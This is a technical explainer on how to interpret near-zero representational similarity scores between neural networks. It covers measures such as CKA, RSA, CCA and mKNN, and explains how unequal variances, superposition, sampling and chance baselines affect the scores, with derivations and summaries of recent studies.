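# Interpreting near-zero similarity scores between neural network representations

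## What a similarity score compares and what a score near zero could mean

Representational similarity measures are statistics that compare how two neural networks encode the same inputs. A researcher gives both networks the same images or sentences, records the activity inside each, and computes a single number from the two records. On most of these measures, one means a perfect match and zero means no match. Machine-learning researchers use the scores to compare layers, training runs and architectures. Neuroscientists, who devised some of the measures, use them to compare brains with models. A score near zero could mean that the two networks learned different things about their inputs, or that they learned much the same things but encode them in a form the measure does not detect.

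### Representations, and why their neurons do not line up

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made up of units called neurons. For each input, each neuron produces one number, called its activation. A layer's representation of *n* inputs is the matrix of its activations, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Below, X and Y are the representations of two networks. A feature is a property of the input that a network encodes, such as the presence of a wheel in a picture or the tense of a verb. A single neuron may encode a feature, or many neurons may encode it together.

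The rows of X and Y match because both networks received the same inputs (or matched pairs of image and caption, where one network takes images and the other text), but the columns do not. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the procedure ties a given role to a given position in the layer. If two neurons swap places along with their connections, the network still computes the same function. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, describe a broader set of changes that also preserve the computation. The next layer multiplies X by a weight matrix W. If X becomes XA, for any invertible matrix A, and W becomes A⁻¹W, the product stays the same, although every column of the representation may change.

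In a neuroscience example from *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Wei, 2021), the responses of two neurons to the orientation of an edge follow sine curves a quarter of a cycle apart. As the edge turns, the pair of activations traces a circle. Rotating that circle changes which orientation each neuron prefers but leaves the distance between the responses to any two edges unchanged. Comparing the original and rotated responses neuron by neuron would therefore show a difference, while comparing distances would show none.

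The two networks often differ in width too, which means many neurons could have no partner even in principle. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) add in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* that nobody can usually say what any one dimension encodes, so there is no independent account of what the two networks should agree on.

A measure therefore has to treat some differences as irrelevant. A measure is invariant to a change in a representation if that change leaves its score the same. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) point out in their survey, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, that a measure cannot tell apart two representations that differ only by a change to which it is invariant. Three kinds of change matter most here. A rotation (the term includes reflections and reorderings of neurons) preserves all distances and angles between inputs. A uniform rescaling multiplies every activation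 by the same positive number. An invertible linear map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so it generally alters distances and angles, but another linear map can undo it.

### The measures

In the formulas below, each column of X and Y has mean zero, and ‖M‖ is the Frobenius norm of a matrix M, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

**Linear CKA.** Centered kernel alignment starts from the table of inner products between every pair of inputs, XXᵀ for one network and YYᵀ for the other. The score is the cosine similarity between the two tables:

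CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

The numerator also equals, up to a constant, the sum of the squared covariances between every neuron in one network and every neuron in the other. CKA is therefore exactly zero only when no neuron in X is linearly correlated with any neuron in Y. High-variance directions in the activations count for much more than low-variance ones.

**Representational similarity analysis (RSA)** computes the distance between each network's representations of every pair of inputs, which gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 distances per network for *n* inputs. It then correlates the two lists of distances, usually by rank, so the result can be negative. RSA's invariances depend on which distance the analyst chooses. Euclidean distance, for example, makes it invariant to rotation. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) notes that RSA becomes equivalent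 to CKA after one additional centering step.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of neurons in X and a weighted sum of neurons in Y that correlate as strongly as possible. It then repeats the search, requiring each new pair of sums to be uncorrelated with the earlier pairs. The score is the mean of these correlations ρᵢ, or of their squares. CCA does not account for how much variance each direction carries, which makes it invariant to any invertible linear map. Kornblith and colleagues prove that no measure with this invariance can distinguish between representations whose rank equals the number of inputs. If both layers have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, CCA will typically return a perfect score whatever the layers encode.

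*SVCCA* (singular vector CCA) keeps only the directions of largest variance in each representation, usually enough to cover 99 percent of the total, and runs CCA on them.

*PWCCA* (projection-weighted CCA) replaces the mean of the canonical correlations ρᵢ with a weighted mean, Σαᵢρᵢ / Σαᵢ. Each weight αᵢ is the sum of the absolute inner products between the i-th canonical direction and each neuron of X, so the score depends on the neuron axes and on which network is used as X.

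**Procrustes distance.** This measure rotates one representation onto the other as closely as possible and reports the squared gap that remains:

d(X, Y) = min over rotations R of ‖XR − Y‖²

Unlike the other scores, this distance is near zero when the two representations are nearly identical. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) scale both representations to norm one before computing the distance, so it lies between zero and two.

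**Linear regression R²** is the share of variance in X's neurons that linear combinations of Y's neurons explain. It equals 1 − min‖X − YB‖² / ‖X‖², where the minimum is over all matrices B. Swapping X and Y can change the score. Y may predict X well while X predicts Y badly, for instance because X lacks something that Y encodes.

**mKNN.** Mutual k-nearest-neighbour overlap finds, for each input i, the set N(i) of the k inputs closest to it in each network, and averages the share that the two sets have in common:

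mKNN(X, Y) = (1/nk) · Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)|

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) preferred mKNN to CKA because CKA also depends on agreement about the distances between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates. mKNN stays the same under any change that preserves the order of distances from each input, even if the change distorts the space enough to lower CKA. The choice of k matters because the mKNN score trivially goes to one as k approaches the sample size (*Back into Plato's Cave*, 2026).

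| Measure | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by uniform rescaling | Unchanged by any invertible linear map | Value for no match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| RSA (Euclidean distance) | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| CCA | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the same directions survive the cut | 0 |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no | 0 |
| Procrustes distance | yes | only after normalization | no | 2 (normalized) |
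| Linear regression R² | yes | yes | of the predictor only | 0 |
| mKNN | yes | yes | no | 0 |

If every covariance between the two networks is exactly zero, then CKA, CCA and R² are all zero. But when one score is only close to zero, the others can be much higher. Suppose two networks encode the same two uncorrelated features, with one neuron for each feature. In one network the first feature has 100 times the variance of the second, and in the other the ratio is reversed. Every CCA correlation is 1, and so is R² in both directions, but linear CKA is 200/10,001, or about 0.02.

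### Three senses of "the same features"

Whether those two networks "have the same features" depends on what one means by the phrase, and researchers mean at least three things.

The most lenient sense is *the same information*. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, define it through conditional mutual information. Two representations are equivalent if, once one is known, the other adds no information about the input, and vice versa. The condition ignores the form in which the information is represented. For example, two layers might have one neuron each and receive the same four inputs. One neuron responds with −2, −1, 1 and 2, the other with 1, −2, 2 and −1. Either neuron alone identifies the input, so the information is the same, yet their covariance, linear CKA and mKNN with k = 1 are all exactly zero. This sense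 is probably too lenient for most purposes, because any two layers that give every input its own pattern of activations satisfy it, whether or not they are trained.

A stricter sense is *the same information in a form that a simple map can read*. Almudévar and Ortega fix a family of permitted maps, such as all linear ones, and measure how well the best map in the family reconstructs each representation from the other. The score is the share of variance explained in the worse of the two directions. Enlarging the family never lowers the score, so two representations may be unrelated under rotations, similar under linear maps and equivalent under nonlinear ones. Under linear maps, the pair with reversed variances meets this standard but the pair with four inputs does not. Interpretability researchers often assume something like this sense when they discuss features, because they commonly test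 for a feature by checking whether a linear classifier can read it from the activations.

*The same geometry* is a stricter condition still, because the two networks must place the inputs at the same distances from one another, perhaps up to a common scale. The pair with reversed variances does not meet it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) orders kinds of geometric agreement by strength. Agreement on distances implies agreement on the order of distances, which implies agreement on each input's nearest neighbours. Neither implication holds in reverse, so two models can share neighbours and still disagree on distances.

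Equal distances guarantee that a rotation links the two representations, and a rotation is a linear map that loses no information, so the strictest sense implies the other two. Shared neighbours alone do not guarantee such a map. Geometry and readability are also less distinct than the definitions suggest. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) shows that several popular measures of geometry equal the average agreement between linear decoders fitted to the two representations, and that the measures differ in how they penalize the decoders' weights. A decoder needs large weights to read a feature with little variance, so a measure with a heavy penalty barely counts such a feature, even though it is present.

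### What could produce a score near zero, and how to check

Four explanations are available. They do not exclude one another, and each predicts something about a second measurement.

A score near zero could mean that the networks encode different features. If so, a measure with wider invariances should also give a low score, and a linear map fitted on some of the inputs should fail to predict one representation from the other on the rest. Adding more inputs, or more varied ones, should not change either result. As a positive control, a pair of representations that share features by construction should score high on the same inputs. If it does not, the procedure may be at fault. Klabunde and colleagues note that networks with different outputs must have different representations at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the difference. But outputs are only a partial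 check, because networks with identical outputs may still encode different features.

*The networks encode the same features in a form the measure does not detect.* This can happen through the reversed variances described above or through superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. In either case, adding more inputs of the same kind should change the score little, while a more permissive measure should give a higher score. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) orders measures by the flexibility of the mapping they allow, from matching single neurons through rotation to any linear map, and an analyst can try them in that order. Stitching goes further by feeding one network's activations through a small trained map into the later layers of the other and checking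 whether the combined network can still do the task. Almudévar and Ortega show that success in one direction proves only that one representation contains the information the other network needs, so the test has to be run in both directions.

A rise under a more flexible map is weak evidence by itself. Almudévar and Ortega show that the best achievable score cannot fall as the family of maps grows, and a flexible enough map can link almost any two representations on the inputs used to fit it. In the example with four inputs, a lookup table would translate one neuron into the other perfectly, but it would also do this for any two neurons that give the inputs distinct values. The rise is stronger evidence only if it holds on new inputs and exceeds what the same kind of map achieves for unrelated networks. Even then, a powerful map may have computed the feature itself instead of finding it in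 the representation.

*The sample is too small, or the inputs are too uniform.* A network may encode the difference between cats and trucks, but on a sample of cats that feature is constant, and centering the columns removes it. Only the variation among cats remains, and the networks may well disagree on that. Khaous and Wisniewski stress that no invariance protects against this, because the researcher chooses the inputs before applying the measure. If this is the cause, a broader sample should raise the score, and separate small samples should give unstable values. A positive control that depends on the missing variation should also score low. For mKNN, sample size matters even when variety does not. With k fixed, a larger sample puts closer neighbours around each input, and Shi and colleagues point out that the measure then compares the networks at a finer scale.

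*The score is small but well above chance.* On most measures, unrelated networks do not score exactly zero, and their score depends on the measure, the widths and the number of inputs. A raw score of 0.05 may be below that chance level or far above it. To check, the analyst shuffles the rows of one representation so that its inputs no longer match the other's, recomputes the score, and repeats this many times. If the networks share a little, the true score should exceed nearly all the shuffled ones, and should do so again on new inputs. This result shows that the networks share some structure, but not how much. It could come from one minor shared feature or from many that the measure detects poorly, so the other checks are still needed.

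### Why the explanation matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers study which features a network encodes and how it uses them, often one model at a time. The value of this work depends partly on whether the findings carry over to other models. Huh and colleagues argue that capable models are converging on a shared representation of the world. If they are right, many findings should carry over. A near-zero similarity score between two models seems to be evidence against this, but how strong that evidence is depends on why the score is low.

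Suppose a researcher has found a direction in model A that tracks whether a statement is false, and has built a detector on it. She wants to use the detector on model B, but the similarity score between the two models is close to zero. If B lacks the feature, the detector would give confident but meaningless outputs on B, and she has to start again. If B encodes the feature in another form, she needs a map from B's activations to A's, and should use the most restrictive family of maps that passes the check on fresh inputs. If her sample contained only true statements, the score can't show whether B has the feature, and she should measure again with false statements included. If the score is small but reliably above chance, the models share a few features, and she has to test separately whether this is one of them.

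The right measure for her to consult also depended on the intended use. Almudévar and Ortega let the analyst choose the family of permitted maps to fit the application, and they reject a single universal metric. A linear detector moved from A to B requires only that a linear map can recover the relevant direction of A from B's activations. Linear regression from B's activations to A's tests this, and a low CKA score does not rule it out. A system that retrieves similar documents relies on neighbours instead, so a low mKNN score would be a reason for concern even if a linear map between the models fits well.

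## How networks with the same features can score near zero

Showing that a low score can hide shared features requires networks whose features are known, either because someone wrote them into an equation or because someone trained the networks to compute them. Such networks show two ways that shared features can produce a low score. The same features may have very different variances in each network, or the networks may represent them in superposition. Superposition is harder to diagnose because a linear map can't undo it, as it can a difference in variance.

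### Same features, unequal variances

The two networks with reversed variances from the previous section score about 0.02 on linear CKA. To see why, let a and b be independent features, each with mean zero and variance one. Network A's two neurons have activations (10a, b), and network B's have (a, 10b).

The numerator sums the squared covariances between A's neurons and B's. The two neurons that carry a have covariance 10 × 1 = 10, and so do the two that carry b. The mixed pairs have covariance zero because a and b are independent. The numerator is therefore 10² + 10² = 200. The denominator is a product of two norms, one per network. A's neurons have variances of 100 and 1 and do not covary, so its norm is √(100² + 1²) = √10,001, and B's norm is the same. This gives

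CKA(A, B) = 200 / (√10,001 · √10,001) = 200/10,001 ≈ 0.02

Linear regression scores 1 in both directions, because dividing A's first neuron by 10 and multiplying its second by 10 reproduces B exactly, and reversing those steps recovers A.

Smaller imbalances also lower CKA substantially. If the stronger feature has s times the standard deviation of the weaker one, CKA is 2s²/(s⁴ + 1), which is 0.47 at s = 2 and 0.22 at s = 3. With the tenfold imbalance above, RSA is also 200/10,001 if it uses squared Euclidean distances and an ordinary (not rank) correlation, and a and b are drawn from the same distribution. mKNN is higher, at about 0.13 with many inputs. An input's neighbours fill an ellipse that is long along b in A and long along a in B, and the two ellipses share (4/π)·arctan(1/10) of their area.

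Networks that give the same output for every input can still score near zero. Many networks use the ReLU function, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In such a network, multiplying all the weights into a neuron by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 doesn't change the network's output for any input. Rescaling different neurons in two copies of one network can therefore bring their similarity score close to zero.

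In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) prove that if two networks solve a hard enough task with no more neurons than they need, and an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) matches them at two adjacent layers, then their individual neurons must also match one to one. They conclude that the choice of measure matters little for hard tasks. For ReLU networks, however, the theorem allows each neuron's scale to differ between the networks, which is all the two-feature example requires. CKA on unnormalized activations can therefore be low even where the theorem holds.

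Dividing each neuron by its standard deviation before computing the score raises CKA to 1 in the example, but only because each feature has its own neuron. Rotating both networks' activations by 45 degrees turns A's neurons into (10a + b)/√2 and (10a − b)/√2. Each has variance 50.5, so standardizing them changes only the overall scale, and CKA stays at 0.02. Whitening, which equalizes the variance of every direction, raises CKA to 1 in the rotated case too. But whitened CKA is invariant to any invertible linear map, so, like CCA, it returns perfect scores when neurons outnumber inputs.

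### When variance does not track importance

Whether the score of 0.02 is misleading depends on whether a feature's variance reflects its importance to the network's computation. If it does, A and B differ in something important, and the low score is a fair summary. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, tested this by training networks to compute several equally important features.

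In the simplest experiment, a small fully connected network had 32 binary inputs and two outputs. The easy output was the value of one input, and the hard output was the parity of four others (whether an odd number of them were on). The network learned both perfectly, including on inputs it had not seen in training. If a feature's variance depended only on its role, the two features should have had equal variance, since each determined one output.

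Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature explained over 50 percent of the variance in the layer just before the outputs, while the hard one explained about 5 percent.

The network used the low-variance signal to produce its answers. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the typical activations when a feature was present and when it was absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer on that feature for every test input, and changed its answer on the other feature only when the change to the activations was extreme. Yet when they kept only the two directions of largest variance, the network still got the easy feature right but fell to chance on the hard one, which needed at least four directions.

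CKA makes the imbalance worse because it squares the variances. Suppose two networks compute the same hard feature, which accounts for 5 percent of the variance in each, and each also computes a different easy feature, which accounts for 50 percent. Ignoring the remaining variance, their CKA is 5²/(50² + 5²), or about 0.01, although they share one of their two features.

RSA scores for the trained networks were misleading in the way this arithmetic suggests. Lampinen and colleagues trained five networks for each of many pairs of features and compared them all. Two networks that both computed parities could score as less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy features. In the 2025 paper, a network trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained on the easy feature alone and very different from those trained on the hard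 feature alone.

Part of the low similarity between networks with the same hard task is real, though. Networks can compute the same nonlinear feature in several ways, which keep different information about the input. The simplest case is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. One network might use a neuron for "at least one is on" and another for "both are on", and subtract the second from the first. A second network might use a neuron for "only the left is on" and another for "only the right is on", and add them. Over the four possible inputs, linear CKA between these two pairs of neurons is 0.2, and R² is one third in both directions. The pairs share only XOR itself. No map of any kind can recover the rest, because the first network responds identically to "only left" and "only right", and the second responds identically to "both" and "neither". The score is therefore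 too low as a measure of whether both networks compute XOR, but not as a measure of whether they compute it the same way.

Learning order also contributes to the imbalance. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap in variance narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more. The gap closed only when they also counted the variance of every input pattern relevant to the hard feature, which covers all the ways of computing it. Rarer features accounted for less variance than common ones of equal difficulty.

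The bias itself is more predictable than which feature it favours. With dropout (randomly silencing neurons in training) and the Adam optimizer, the small networks slightly favoured the hard feature. In a vision experiment, two kinds of network learned to report both an object's colour and its shape, and colour was easier for both. Convolutional networks without residual connections, the shortcuts that carry activations past a layer, gave most variance to colour, while ResNets, which have such connections, gave most to shape. Like the pair (10a, b) and (a, 10b), these trained networks share features but weight them differently, so a variance-weighted measure would probably understate what they share.

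In *Similarity-Based Representation Factorization for Revealing Interpretable Dimensions in Representational Data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) simulated how often RSA misses a low-variance dimension. They built tables of similarities among 50 objects from five known dimensions, taken from a model of human similarity judgments, and added noise. To test for each dimension, they correlated the table it would produce alone with the full table. RSA usually detected high-variance dimensions, such as whether an object is related to food, but its detection rate dropped sharply for low-variance ones, such as "fluffy/soft". Splitting the table into separate dimensions before testing kept the detection rate high, although the comparison somewhat favours this method because it was given the true number of dimensions. That advantage doesn't explain RSA's weakness, which arises because a low-variance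 dimension has little effect on the full table and therefore on the correlation.

### More features than neurons

Under superposition, a layer encodes more features (n) than it has neurons (m), so the features' directions cannot all be at right angles. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) derived how this affects similarity scores between two networks that encode exactly the same features.

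Let z be the list of n feature values for one input. Network A's activations are y = E_A z, where the encoding matrix E_A has one row per neuron and one column per feature. Network B has its own matrix, E_B. The features have mean zero and variance one and do not correlate with one another. The inner product between A's activations for inputs i and j is then

yᵢᵀyⱼ = zᵢᵀ(E_AᵀE_A)zⱼ = zᵢᵀG_A zⱼ

The matrix G_A = E_AᵀE_A is the Gram matrix of the encoding. Its diagonal holds the squared length of each feature's direction, and its other entries hold the overlaps between directions. With many inputs, CKA approaches

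CKA(A, B) ≈ Tr(G_A G_B) / (‖G_A‖ · ‖G_B‖)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The feature values have dropped out of the formula, so the score depends only on how the two networks arrange their features. Liu and colleagues show that RSA has the same limit when it correlates inner products instead of distances. The two-feature example is a special case, with diagonal Gram matrices: 100 and 1 for A, 1 and 100 for B. The formula again gives 200/10,001.

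Now suppose that the two encodings are random and independent, with entries of mean zero and variance one. The numerator, Tr(G_A G_B), equals the sum of the squared entries of E_B E_Aᵀ. This matrix has m² entries. Each is a sum of n products of independent numbers, so its expected square is n, and the total is m²n. The denominator requires the squared entries of E_A E_Aᵀ. Its m diagonal entries are each close to n and contribute about mn². Its other entries, roughly m² of them, have an expected square of n and contribute about m²n. Dividing one total by the other gives

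CKA ≈ m²n / (mn² + m²n) = m / (m + n)

For 50 neurons and 1,000 features, this is 50/1,050, or about 0.05, although the networks have every feature in common.

Unlike in the two-feature example, linear regression also fails here. A's 50 neurons are weighted sums of the 1,000 features, so every linear combination of them lies in the 50-dimensional space they span. B's neurons are weighted sums in unrelated directions. On average, a random direction has 50/1,000 of its squared length inside A's space, so R² is also about 0.05. The mean squared correlation from CCA has the same expected value. Switching to a measure that is invariant to more linear transformations therefore doesn't raise the score here, although it settles the question when variances differ.

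The features may still be recoverable, because only a few are active for any one input. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies when one can reconstruct a long list of numbers from a few weighted sums of them. If at most k of the n features are nonzero at once, a random encoding allows exact recovery with high probability once the number of neurons is on the order of k ln(n/k). With 1,000 features, five of them active, this is 5 × ln 200, or about 26, and 50 neurons is nearly twice that. With 20 active, it is about 78, and 50 neurons may be too few. These figures are approximate, since the true threshold may differ by a constant factor.

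Recovering the features requires a nonlinear procedure that finds the smallest set of active features that explains the activations, and this set changes from input to input. The two networks contain the same information, but their representations are far from linearly equivalent.

RSA and CKA come out this low even though the encodings suited to compressed sensing roughly preserve the distances between sparse inputs. When few features are active, most pairs of inputs share none, so their true inner products are all close to zero. RSA and CKA depend on the differences between pairs, and the small distortions from each encoding are larger in total than those differences.

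| | Same features, reversed variances | Same features, independent random encodings (50 neurons, 1,000 features) | Disjoint, independent features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.02 | about 0.05 | 0 |
| Linear regression R² | 1 | about 0.05 | 0 |
| R² for B's neurons from A's features, after sparse recovery | 1 (no recovery needed) | near 1 if few enough features are active | 0 |

The values assume unlimited inputs. In a finite sample, chance also lifts the scores for disjoint features above zero.

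### Simulations with known features

Liu and colleagues checked the formulas on 16,384 simulated inputs with 1,000 features, 2 to 64 of them active at a time. For each setting they drew 200 pairs of random encodings. RSA, CKA and regression scores all followed the predicted curves. Scores were low even with enough neurons that the features should be easy to recover. For example, with two active features (k = 2, n = 1,000), five times k ln(n/k) is 62 neurons, and the formula for CKA predicts a score of 0.06.

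They then simulated pairs that shared only some of their features. Each network encoded 1,000, and the share in common, u, ranged from 70 to 100 percent. Some pairs with partial overlap scored higher than pairs with full overlap, because their layers were less compressed. Extending the calculation above to unequal widths and partial overlap gives

CKA ≈ u · √(m_A m_B) / √((m_A + 1,000)(m_B + 1,000))

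Suppose there are 50 active features, so that k ln(n/k) is about 150, and network A has 449 neurons, about three times that number. If B has 150 neurons and encodes all of A's features, CKA is about 0.20. If B has 449 neurons and encodes only 70 percent of them, CKA is about 0.22. Ranking by raw score would therefore put the pair with less overlap first. The formula shows that ranking is safe when all the pairs have the same widths and number of features, because more overlap then means a higher expected score.

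Liu and colleagues acknowledge that independent encodings are the worst case. Networks with similar architectures and training may arrange their features similarly, which would raise the score. Some evidence for this comes from visual neuroscience, where cells tuned to the same prominent features, such as faces, recur across individuals and species. The derivation also assumes that features are uncorrelated, but real features tend to occur together. Liu and colleagues expect the qualitative result to hold but have not measured the effect of these correlations.

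The assumption of equal variances matters at least as much. If the features have variances λᵢ, the same in both networks, the calculation still holds with n replaced by (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², the effective number of features. If the variance of the i-th feature is proportional to 1/i, the effective number for 1,000 features is only about 34, and CKA for 50 neurons rises from 0.05 to about 0.6, even though the encodings are still random and independent. A few strong features in common are enough to keep the score well above zero. The experiments by Lampinen and colleagues suggest that trained networks often do have the same strong features, because many of them give more variance to easy features. Superposition alone is therefore a weaker explanation for a near-zero score between trained networks than 0.05 implies. It becomes more plausible if the networks also differ in which features have the most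 variance.

### Recovering the features

Even when recovery is possible in principle, a practical method may not achieve it. Liu and colleagues tried TopK sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rewrite activations as a longer list with only a few active entries. TopK SAEs keep the k largest entries and set the rest to zero.

In one experiment the SAEs were supervised, so they were trained on the true feature values. Each compressed 1,024 features into a smaller number of neurons and learned to reconstruct the features from them. Training two SAEs from different random starts produced two different encodings of the same features, this time learned rather than random. Regression between the raw activations still gave lower scores the more the layer compressed the features. But the features recovered from one network predicted the other's neurons with an R² near 1, until the number of neurons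 fell below the threshold for recovery. This rules out lost information as the cause of the low raw scores. The supervised method does not help with real networks, because nobody has their true features to train on.

Liu and colleagues therefore also trained unsupervised SAEs, using only the activations. The R² between the features recovered from the two networks was well above that for the raw activations, and came close to the supervised result where compressed sensing theory predicts that the features can be recovered. These SAEs had exactly as many entries as there were true features, and the correct number of active entries. With real networks, an analyst has to guess both numbers, and SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starts can learn different features.

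Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, studied a stricter kind of measure, which pairs individual neurons. Soft matching finds the pairing between two layers that gives the highest average correlation, and splits a neuron's match among several partners when the layers differ in width. If a neuron in one network carries a single feature and its partner mixes n features equally, their correlation is 1/√n, which is 0.58 for three features and 0.1 for a hundred. Correlation also drops when neurons in both networks mix the same number of features but group them differently. If one network pairs features as (1, 2), (3, 4) and so on, and the other as (2, 3), (4, 5) and so on, the best-matched neurons share one of their two features and correlate at 0.5.

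To test whether training produces such differences, Longon and colleagues trained small autoencoders to compress 64 known features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons, with two random initializations for each size. The weights show which features each neuron encodes. For the features both networks represented, almost no neuron had a match above 0.5 in the other network. Comparing SAE entries instead of neurons raised the soft-matching score sharply at 16 and 32 neurons. At 32, where both networks represented nearly all the features, the score approached 1.

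At 8 neurons, the score fell instead. Longon and colleagues suspect that the two networks shared few features because each had room for so few. If so, the low score reflected a real difference between the networks, and separating the features did not hide it, as it should not if the method can distinguish the two explanations.

### Pretrained networks

The true features of a large pretrained network are unknown, so evidence from these networks is indirect. If superposition lowers scores computed from raw activations, scores computed from SAE entries should be higher. Liu and colleagues tested this on DINO, an image model trained without labels, and CLIP, which learned to match images with captions. They compared 630 pairs of layers on 50,000 images, holding out 10,000 for testing. For most pairs, one layer's SAE entries predicted the other layer's activations better than the first layer's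 raw activations did.

That result is consistent with superposition, but the design gives the SAE entries two other advantages. They outnumber the neurons two to one, so the regression has twice as many predictors. Liu and colleagues also trained the SAEs for each pair jointly, requiring each layer's entries to reconstruct both layers' activations. Each SAE had therefore already learned to predict the other layer nonlinearly, while the prediction from neurons was purely linear. Testing on new images guards against memorization, but a nonlinear predictor can beat a linear one on new images even without superposition.

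A separate control would address each advantage. An untrained SAE with random weights and the same size and sparsity would show how much comes from the extra dimensions alone. An SAE trained on only one layer would remove the benefit of joint training. Comparing the SAE with an ordinary nonlinear network of the same size would test whether sparse features matter, as opposed to nonlinearity in general. Liu and colleagues report none of these controls. They do repeat the test using SAE reconstructions as targets instead of the real activations, and find the same pattern. But those reconstructions are in superposition by construction, so the result confirms that the theory works when its assumptions hold, without showing whether they hold for DINO and CLIP.

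Longon and colleagues used a better design for this purpose, training a separate SAE for each network and including randomly initialized SAEs as baselines. They compared pairs of ResNet50s and pairs of vision transformers, trained on the same images from different random starts. With soft matching, using SAE entries raised the score at both transformer layers tested and at ResNet50's deeper layer, but lowered it at ResNet50's intermediate layer.

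Regression results were also mixed. SAE entries from one network generally predicted the other network's raw neurons better than the first network's raw neurons did. They also predicted responses in the human visual cortex better, by 13.9 percent for ResNet50 and 3.5 percent for the transformer in the subject reported. The SAEs were trained without brain data, so joint training cannot explain those gains. But when SAE entries replaced the neurons of both networks, the regression score was lower than with raw neurons in every case except the 32-neuron toy model. Longon and colleagues attribute this to reconstruction errors that accumulate across two SAEs.

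Longon and colleagues similarly suggest that the drop at ResNet50's intermediate layer occurs because its features are simple and already well separated, so the SAE adds errors without much benefit. This is plausible, but it treats a rise in similarity as evidence of superposition and a fall as a fault in the SAE. Testing the explanation properly would require an independent measure of how much superposition a layer contains. The researchers could inspect how features were arranged in their toy models but not in the trained networks. They accept that, in the trained networks, the SAEs may have constructed new representations instead of separating existing ones.

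## What score unrelated networks would get

The formulas in the previous section assume an unlimited number of inputs. On a finite sample, two unrelated networks might score about 0.01 on mKNN but 0.5 or more on CKA.

### Why the chance level is rarely zero

Unrelated neurons still correlate slightly in any finite sample. Linear CKA sums the squared covariances between every neuron in one layer and every neuron in the other, so these small correlations add up instead of cancelling out. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that if two layers are independent and each has uncorrelated neurons of variance one, this sum averages d_A·d_B/(n − 1), where d_A and d_B are the widths of the layers and n is the number of inputs.

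The chance level for a particular pair of layers follows from asking what happens when someone shuffles the inputs of one network. Let K_A and K_B be the two centered tables of inner products between inputs. The numerator of CKA multiplies each cell of K_A by the matching cell of K_B and adds up the results. Shuffling network B's inputs moves the diagonal cells of K_B around the diagonal and the other cells around the rest of the table. On average, each diagonal cell then equals Tr(K_B)/n. Centering makes the whole table sum to zero, so each of the other cells averages −Tr(K_B)/(n(n − 1)). Multiplying by the cells of K_A and adding up gives

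Tr(K_A)·Tr(K_B)/n + Tr(K_A)·Tr(K_B)/(n(n − 1)) = Tr(K_A)·Tr(K_B)/(n − 1)

The denominator of CKA, ‖K_A‖·‖K_B‖, stays the same under shuffling. Dividing by it gives the form in which Shi and colleagues state the result:

expected CKA = √(PR_A · PR_B) / (n − 1), where PR = Tr(K)² / ‖K‖²

PR, the participation ratio, measures how many directions the sampled activations effectively vary in. It equals (Σλᵢ)²/Σλᵢ², where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal directions. If the activations vary equally in 50 directions, PR is 50. If one direction has nearly all the variance, PR is close to 1, however wide the layer is.

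Suppose the activations are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all d directions, and the width d equals the number of inputs n. The true participation ratio is then d, but the ratio measured from the sample is lower, about nd/(n + d), because some directions vary more than others by chance. When d = n, this is n/2, so the expected CKA of two unrelated layers is (n/2)/(n − 1), or about 0.5.

For isotropic layers of equal width, the expected value is about d/(n + d). Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, use a version for unequal widths and check it on random matrices. They kept one matrix at 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns and varied the number of columns in the other from 10 to 250,000. For these unrelated matrices, the formula predicts a CKA of 0.07 when the second has 10 columns, 0.5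 when it has 1,024 and 0.71 when it has 250,000.

mKNN has a much lower chance level. In unrelated networks, the k nearest neighbours of an input are two random selections from the other n − 1 inputs. They share k²/(n − 1) members on average, so the expected score is k/(n − 1). With k = 10 and n = 1,024, this is about 0.01. Neither the width nor the participation ratio matters. An mKNN of 0.03 on that sample is therefore well above chance, while a CKA of 0.3 may be below it.

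| Measure | Score of unrelated isotropic layers of width d |
|---|---|
| Linear CKA | about d/(n + d) |
| RSA | near 0 |
| mKNN | k/(n − 1) |
| CCA (mean correlation) | highest near d = n |
| SVCCA | changes little with width |
| PWCCA | close to 1 once d reaches n |
| Procrustes distance | falls below its no-match value as d/n grows |
| Linear regression R², on the inputs used to fit it | about d/(n − 1), up to 1 |
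| Linear regression R², on new inputs | 0 or below |

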